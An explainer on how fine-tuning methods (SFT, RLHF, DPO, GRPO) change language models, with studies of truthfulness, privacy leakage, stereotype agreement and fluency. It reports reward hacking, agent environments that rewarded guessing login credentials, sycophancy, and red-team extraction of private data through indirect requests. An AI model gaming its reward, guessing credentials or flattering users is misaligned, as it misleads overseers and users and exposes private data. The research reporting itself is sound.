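# Fine-tuning language models for safety, factuality and privacy: what it changes and what it leaves in place

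## What does fine-tuning do to a pretrained language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is any further training, either on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a chosen reward. Nearly every chatbot in public use was pretrained and then fine-tuned, usually several times. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions, follow instructions, state fewer falsehoods, keep personal information private and refuse dangerous requests. Engineers often call all training after pretraining "post-training".

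Fine-tuning adjusts the billions of numbers (parameters) that pretraining set, which changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Fine-tuning methods differ in their training signal, which can be example answers, comparisons between answers, or scores from a program or another model.

### Pretraining and the base model

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of grammar, fact, style and computer code, along with the errors and prejudices of the people who wrote the text.

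A base model continues text, and nothing in its training marks a question as something to answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. After the words "What is the capital of France?" the pretrained version may add "(2 points)", as if the line came from an exam paper. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a base model and a fine-tuned one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. In this instance both models gave the right name, and fine-tuning changed the text around it and where the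 output ended.

Experts could get useful work out of base models by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was the answer, for instance by putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, but most people will not do that.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the order of stages that later recipes build on, in the course of turning GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): people write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Training minimises this loss:

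$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example answer, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts and answers, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to $y_t$ after $x$ and $y_{<t}$. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one of 0.9 adds 0.11, so the loss falls as the model gives the example answer's tokens higher probabilities.

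This is the pretraining loss, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions. This is called "prompt masking". They also make smaller adjustments at each step. In Lambert's example, OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was thirty times smaller in SFT than in pretraining. Developers also wrap each message in special tokens that show whether it comes from the user or the assistant. After fine-tuning, the most likely continuation of the token that opens the assistant's turn is an answer.

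CSET points out that imitation is limited because good answers are expensive to write and the model will copy the writers' mistakes. SFT also has no direct way to mark an answer as bad, so the loss doesn't distinguish between excellent and disastrous answers that are missing from the dataset.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Judging is easier than writing, and someone who could not write a good summary of a long article can often pick the better of two. So developers sample several answers to the same prompt from the SFT model and ask people to compare them. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

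People cannot sit in on the millions of answers that reinforcement learning goes through, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The link between that number and the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

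$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so rewards rank answers to the same prompt, but there is no natural zero above which an answer is "good".

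To fit the reward model, developers choose its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the answer that the labeler chose and $y_l$ the one that the labeler rejected. A gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.31; the same gap in the wrong direction costs 1.31.

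Training on human preferences produces an estimate of what particular people would choose. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and wrote that the procedure fits a model to that group's preferences, not to broader "human values." Labelers who cannot check a claim have to judge the answer by how it looks, so CSET warns that training on their approval can produce answers that only seem good.

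### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is this procedure with a reward that comes from human comparisons. Its usual objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

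In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, $y$ is an answer that the tuned model produces, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the tuned model's answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the formula penalizes this divergence. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the tuned model makes an answer about 20 times as probable as the reference model does, the log-ratio is about 3 and the answer loses about 0.3 from its reward.

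*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, so a language model that drifts far from them can get high scores for bad text, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking. Second, the penalty keeps some variety in the answers. Without it, the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

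The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned model, and $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because it is a sum over every possible answer, so reinforcement learning only approximates the solution. The formula implies that the ideal tuned model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted, so an answer with zero probability before training has zero after. At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability, relative to other answers, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so an answer that the reference model almost never produced can become common.

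Ouyang and colleagues trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO subtracts this estimate from the reward the answer received to get the answer's "advantage". Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much one update can improve the training objective by changing any token's probability.

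### Direct preference optimization

RLHF in this form needs a model to train, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, and constant sampling of new answers. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around most of it. They solved the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. So $Z(x)$ cancels, and the preference loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

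$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer $y_w$, the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\rho_l$ is the log-ratio of the rejected answer $y_l$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is again the set of preference pairs. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised $\rho_w$ to +2 (the chosen answer is about 7 times as probable as under the reference model) and lowered $\rho_l$ to −3 (the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable). The margin inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62. Treated as a reward model, the tuned model gives a 62% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer.

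Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A log-ratio of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one gives the same margin of 0.5, even though both answers have become less probable than they were before training. The probability they lost must go to answers that no labeler saw.

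DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling new responses from the model. According to Lambert, it was the leading method in open recipes from late 2023 through 2024.

### Group-relative optimization and automatic rewards

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps reinforcement learning and drops the value model. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the group's average reward takes the place of the value model's estimate:

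$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th answer, $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation within the group, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage, which applies to every token of that answer. If one answer in four is right and has a reward of 1 while the others have 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then gets an advantage of +1.7, and each wrong answer gets −0.6. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and kept a KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

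If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had to avoid this problem when training a model to get out of a room. Every attempt would have succeeded within the 20 steps that the original games allowed, so the paper cut the limit to between 4 and 7. It also left out the division by the standard deviation, the KL penalty and the reference model. GRPO training therefore does not always include something that holds the tuned model near its starting point.

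GRPO first took its scores from a learned reward model, but it is now often used with automatic checkers, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rules of this kind for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's own report, says the developers chose rules because they had found that a neural reward model may invite reward hacking in training at that scale. A checker is harder to fool on the point it checks, but it covers only questions with a checkable answer, and it gives full reward to a correct answer even if the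 reasoning was faulty.

For tasks without a single right answer, developers can use another language model to judge the outputs. CSET describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model with written instructions does the ranking that human labelers did in RLHF. Constitutional AI, a method that the developer Anthropic published in 2022, adds a stage of fine-tuning before this. Anthropic first trained a model to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful requests, and then prompted it to give harmful answers. The model criticised and revised those answers. Anthropic fine-tuned it on the revisions and finally applied reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

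A newer form gives the judge a rubric. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a system for training models that write research reports, the judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4, and a weighted average of the marks becomes the rubric reward. If two criteria have weights 3 and 1, full marks on the first and half marks on the second give (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/4, or 0.875. The rubric reward makes up 50% of the total reward, format and citation quality 20% each, and the use of search tools 10%. Unlike a string comparison, this kind of judge can reward a well-supported argument, but it is again a neural network, whose errors the model being trained can exploit.

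### What developers use in 2026

The large developers combine these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes fine-tuning towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Crowd workers choose between answers, and the model goes through reinforcement learning in task environments that include coding and computer use. Some of the computer-use environments accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and Anthropic removed them from later runs. Anthropic also describes using the constitution and crowd workers in this way for another 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.

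Lambert pieces together a newer method from the technical reports of several developers that publish their models' parameters. After a shared SFT stage, these developers train separate specialists, for mathematics or coding for example, with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning. They then merge the specialists' skills into one final model by "multi-teacher on-policy distillation", in which the final model writes its own answers and is trained on the specialists' token probabilities. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten each. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before the merger. For ChatGPT and Claude, Lambert reports many rounds of training but no full published recipe, so the exact share of each method in the most widely used products is not public.

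Fine-tuning also uses more compute than it once did. DeepSeek's R1 made checker-based training famous in early 2025. By Lambert's figures, its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Fine-tuning's share has risen since.

### Factuality, fluency, privacy and capability

Factuality is the degree to which the claims in a model's answers are true. It differs from honesty, which depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues judged that they could not infer a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, though Ouyang and colleagues used the word only for made-up information in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text in the prompt. A model can also avoid a false claim by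 abstaining, or declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge. To abstain at the right moments, it needs some calibration, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Fluency is how natural, coherent and readable a text is, whether or not it is true. An invented reference to a scientific article, with plausible authors and a plausible title, is still fluent. Pretraining on human writing already makes a model quite fluent. Labelers can recognize fluency at a glance, but checking a fact may take them an hour.

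Privacy has two senses that call for different remedies. The first concerns memorisation, where a model stores training text that the right prompt can extract word for word, such as a private telephone number from a web page. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this by filtering personal information out of their training prompts. The second is contextual privacy, which means sharing information only where the norms of the situation allow it. For example, a medical assistant should pass a diagnosis to the treating specialist but keep it from the patient's employer. Filtering the training data doesn't protect contextual privacy, because the diagnosis may appear only in the conversation, and a model that has memorised nothing can still disclose it to the wrong person.

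A model's behaviour differs from its capabilities, which are the things it can do under some input or after slight further training, whether or not it normally does them. Rafailov and colleagues based their case for preference training on this difference. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should still write good code. A model should recognise a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not state it as true in half of its answers. In both examples, the developer *wants* the knowledge to stay while the behaviour changes.

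Developers may want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but the same fine-tuning methods may not do this. According to CSET's explainer, current fine-tuning does not remove harmful capabilities and only keeps models from expressing them in most circumstances. Lambert similarly thinks that ordinary post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, but that this is no longer a full account once developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, and runs some of its tests for dangerous abilities on those. Suppression stops a capability from showing in behaviour but leaves it in the model, where someone with a clever prompt or a copy of the parameters may bring it back. If the capability were removed, the model would have to learn it again almost from scratch.

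## Does training on general human preferences make a model more truthful and private?

Preference training makes a model produce more of what raters choose, and raters may choose an answer because it is true, or because it is long or agreeable. As ratings rise, truthfulness and privacy may therefore improve, stay the same or get worse. Early evidence on truthfulness was encouraging, but a more detailed study in 2025 found that both truthfulness and privacy got worse.

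### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to produce InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers for SFT, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model and 31,000 prompts without labels for PPO. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3.

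Truthfulness improved on two measures. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The other measure was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that often elicit common misconceptions. People judged whether the models' answers were both truthful and informative, so a model could not score well by giving only noncommittal answers. InstructGPT had a small but significant lead, except at 1.3 billion parameters, where it did slightly worse than GPT-3. Human judges were important because two of the benchmark's creators had pointed out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

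The results on toxicity (rude or abusive language) depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was *more* toxic. Training seems to have improved the model's ability to follow instructions more than it reduced toxicity in general. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, and the researchers did not measure privacy leakage.

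### The alignment tax

Preference training can also cost a model some of its abilities, which researchers call an alignment tax. After PPO, the InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including translation and questions about a given passage. To reduce the loss, OpenAI added a term to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

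$x$ is a stretch of text from the pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}$, $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives it, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the term. Each update now raises the reward while keeping the model good at predicting ordinary text. Adding this term worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, probably because the KL penalty applies only to the answers the model writes to its training prompts, while pretraining text is much more varied. With the extra term, the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. It still scored lower on translation and on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. Labelers liked its answers about as much as before.

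How much preference training reduces a model's accuracy depends on the model's size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests, but the two largest gained accuracy when they answered without worked examples in the prompt. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which the large models did not improve on their base versions.

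### A test after each stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured several kinds of trustworthiness before and after each training stage. They used Meta's Llama-7B and three models from Pythia, an open research suite, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The training data were about 100,000 preference pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpful-and-harmless dataset. Li and colleagues first ran SFT on the chosen answers, then trained two separate versions of the resulting model, one with PPO and one with DPO.

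The truthfulness test used the 817 TruthfulQA questions in multiple-choice form. For each question, such as whether more people are alive today than have died in the past, the model saw four or five answers and had to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by an average of 25%, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the drop.

The privacy test had 1,800 prompts, 100 for each of 18 kinds of personal information. The model received the information and an instruction to keep it private, then a request to reveal it. In one example, the system message (the developer's standing instructions) said that phone numbers were private. The user then listed four people's numbers and asked for one of them, and the model gave it. Leakage rose by 12%, mostly during PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues think this happened because comparisons based on helpfulness taught the models to comply with the latest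 request, but not why privacy matters.

Agreement with stereotypes changed the most. The researchers asked the model whether it agreed with 1,152 biased statements about 24 demographic groups. The rate of agreement rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, an average increase of 150%, again mostly because of SFT. They suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Toxicity barely changed. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers in the training data as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT, which imitates the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, raised toxicity slightly. PPO and DPO, which also use the contrast with the rejected answers, brought it back down.

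Only machine ethics clearly improved. Given 983 descriptions of wrong actions, the untuned models called 56.8% of them acceptable on average. This fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The study reports this as a 31% improvement, so the figure is relative. If the truthfulness figure is relative too, a 25% loss would take a model from, say, 32% correct to 24%.

### Tracing the changes to training examples

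To find out which training examples were responsible, Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$I(z,z') = -\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the training example, $z'$ the test example and $\ell$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for the curvature of the training loss. Without $H$, the formula is the negative dot product of the two gradients. The influence is then negative if the gradients point the same way, because a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on $z'$, and positive if they point in opposite directions, because learning $z$ makes the model worse at $z'$.

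For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The researchers therefore used an approximation called DataInf, which works through the model layer by layer. They also compressed the change fine-tuning made to each layer, because DataInf is more accurate with fewer parameters.

For the SFT and DPO stages, the study used the loss that each method minimises. PPO has no direct loss on the training pairs, so the study used the reward model's preference loss instead. The test examples were the model's outputs from before and after each stage. The study then reversed the sign of the scores, divided them by the largest absolute score and averaged them. A positive result means that, on balance, the data pushed the model in the direction it actually changed.

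For privacy in Pythia-6.9B, this contribution score was 0.040 for SFT, 0.088 for PPO and 0.124 for DPO, which fits the finding that leakage came mainly from PPO and DPO. For truthfulness in Llama-7B, it was 0.075 for SFT, 0.036 for PPO and −0.018 for DPO, which fits the finding that SFT did most of the damage across the models. The fit is worse for truthfulness in Pythia-6.9B, where SFT scored 0.021 and DPO 0.025. A few examples can also be very influential even when the average score is low.

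Li and colleagues also checked the individual scores of examples that looked harmful, and the scores mostly agreed with intuition. In one example, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the answer begins by saying that some stereotypes are well-founded. They suggest that developers could use such scores to prune a dataset, but they did not remove the examples and retrain, so it remains untested whether pruning would restore what the models lost.

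### Weaknesses in the tests

The best and worst of these results may both come from the model becoming more inclined to answer "Yes". In the stereotype test, "Yes" meant agreeing with a biased statement. In the ethics test, the question was whether an action was wrong, and "Yes" was always correct. A model that answered "Yes" more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. The tests included no unbiased statements or harmless actions that could rule this out, so the 31% improvement is weak evidence of better moral judgement.

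In the privacy test, the user already has the phone number, so a refusal keeps nothing secret from them. The test measures whether the model puts the system message above the user's request. This matters in practice because companies often write their confidentiality rules in the system message, but it is a narrow part of privacy.

Guessing among four or five options gives 20–25% correct, so small models' truthfulness scores have little room to fall. A multiple-choice test also can't detect the details a model may invent when it writes freely. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, arguing that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But Bai and colleagues had warned in 2022 that naively extrapolating alignment results from small models could mislead researchers.

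### Newer and larger models

Results from newer models contradict the 2025 finding on truthfulness. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including versions saved between training stages. They also used multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but read the answer from the probabilities the model gave to each option's letter. The table shows the share of correct answers, with a dash where they did not test a version from that stage.

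| Base model and training | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 38% | 45% | 47% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu 3 recipe | 41% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's recipe | 41% | – | – | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | – | – | 68% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 39% | – | – | 54% |

Every final model did better than its base model. Where results are available for each stage, SFT brought most of the gain, although in Li and colleagues' experiment it did most of the harm. The gain probably wasn't just from learning the format of the questions, because that should also have raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After SFT, OLMo-2 stayed at 56% on MMLU and the Tülu model went from 64% to 63%.

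The training data were also very different. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the SFT mix for OLMo-2-7B contains about 939,000 prompts from 19 sources. The model then undergoes DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as in the Allen Institute for AI's recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024). The reinforcement learning stage improved the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's scores on two mathematics tests and one instruction-following test, but its TruthfulQA score fell by a point. These results therefore reflect whole modern training recipes, in which human preferences are only one part.

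Fine-tuning improved accuracy, but it also made the models assign much higher probabilities to their answers, right or wrong. On MMLU, the final models' median probability for their chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, yet none was right more than 71% of the time. Someone who relied on that probability to spot doubtful answers would often be misled.

Recent evidence on privacy is mixed. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested Apertus, an open Swiss model family with published versions from each training stage. The system message held synthetic records of several people and forbade the model to share one person's data with another. The user did not already have the information. With the 8-billion-parameter model, indirect requests succeeded 71% of the time after SFT, 82% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards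 and 97% after DPO. But with the 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate of direct requests fell from 32% to 4% after DPO. Li and colleagues had used direct requests, so their finding does not carry over unchanged. A model can learn to refuse an obvious request for private data and still reveal the data when the request takes another form.

Chat training seems to make models less likely to leak memorised text. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, gave Llama-2 models passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of real corporate messages, and checked whether they produced the email address that came next. The chat versions leaked far less than the base versions. Longer passages increased leakage from the base models but made little difference to the chat models. However, Meta's chat training included data with safety labels, so training on general preferences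 may not explain the improvement. The addresses may also still be in the model, since further fine-tuning on mathematics or code had no consistent effect on leakage and sometimes increased it.

Other kinds of fine-tuning can do similar damage when the reward leaves out privacy or safety. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) trained research agents from three model families to succeed at their task, which raised privacy leakage in all three. A privacy-aware version of the training lowered it again. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), GRPO training for better reasoning raised measured toxicity under harmless instructions from 18% to 31%. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on a contextual privacy test fell from 91% to 6% after fine-tuning on merely helpful data.

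### What the raters judged

InstructGPT and the 2025 study can both be right, partly because their raters did different jobs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened its contractors and gave them detailed instructions that covered truthfulness and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It also told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty. But the contractors prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness when they labelled the training data.

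Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's crowdworkers a looser task, which was to choose the "more helpful and honest" answer. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but mostly let them follow their own intuitions and didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. In a separate part of the data collection, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of each pair. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

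A reward model trained on such choices can repeat the raters' oversights. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is long and confident, and wrongly gives the number of electors as 270. Anthropic's reward model strongly preferred the confident one. The raters' choices were an even worse guide to privacy, because neither company asked them to judge whether an answer kept private information confidential.

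The raters cannot be the whole explanation, though. Bai and colleagues trained their models on the same body of comparisons that Li and colleagues drew from, and multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores rose for the large models, with bigger gains at larger sizes. Size may therefore matter, but the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Yao and colleagues tested also improved, so small models do not always lose truthfulness.

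SFT may also explain the difference. Bai and colleagues skipped SFT on the chosen answers, the stage that caused most of the damage in the 2025 study, and went straight to reinforcement learning. A chosen answer in their dataset is only the better of two language model outputs, so SFT can teach the model to copy a false answer. Ouyang and colleagues did use SFT, but on answers that people had written for that purpose. None of these studies changed the raters' instructions while keeping the model and the training stages the same, so it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the raters and how much from SFT.

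## What does human feedback do to fluency, style and variety?

Human feedback makes a model's answers more pleasing to read, but raters tend to reward length, a confident tone and agreement with the user, which have little to do with truth. Training on their choices also makes the model's answers more alike. Whether accuracy suffers depends mostly on whether true answers get a higher reward than false ones that read just as well.

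### How researchers measure fluency

The simplest way to measure fluency is to ask people, who either mark mistakes in grammar and spelling or give the text a score, for example from 1 to 5. Researchers can also compute perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y$ is the text, $|y|$ its length in tokens, and $p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ the probability the scoring model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Garbled text has a high perplexity, but a dull sentence repeated ten times has a very low one, so perplexity is only a rough guide to fluency.

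Many studies instead use a pairwise win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks one model's answer over another's. The judge can be a person or a strong language model such as GPT-4. A win rate reflects everything that influenced the judge, so it can't separate fluency from accuracy or tone.

Language models no longer differ noticeably in grammar. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked the output of four models and marked language mistakes in only about 1% of texts. That leaves mostly style for human feedback to change.

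The same study helps explain why raters judge by style. One group of workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group gave each text an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Workers also agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Scoring a pair of texts paid only 30 pence, so workers had little reason to spend time checking facts.

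First impressions also seem to affect workers' judgments. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The workers correctly called them irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

### GPT-2 learns to copy

OpenAI ran into this problem in one of the first attempts to train a language model on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each task, labelers picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times. The researchers instructed them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying.

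GPT‑2 learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. The table combines the copying and accuracy figures from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 articles or posts per task.

| Training | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base GPT-2) | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
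| SFT | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| SFT, then human feedback | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

A copied sentence usually stays true, so the labelers' shortcut made the model more accurate here. The models that paraphrased the text wrote plausible summaries but often swapped names or ran separate sentences together.

The labelers also preferred the copying model's summaries to ones written by people, in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. They liked summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the text even more. OpenAI's researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They concluded that labelers in a hurry had followed a simple rule of picking summaries that copied. The company had trouble checking the labelers' work because new judgments were constantly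 feeding into training.

### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving five models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

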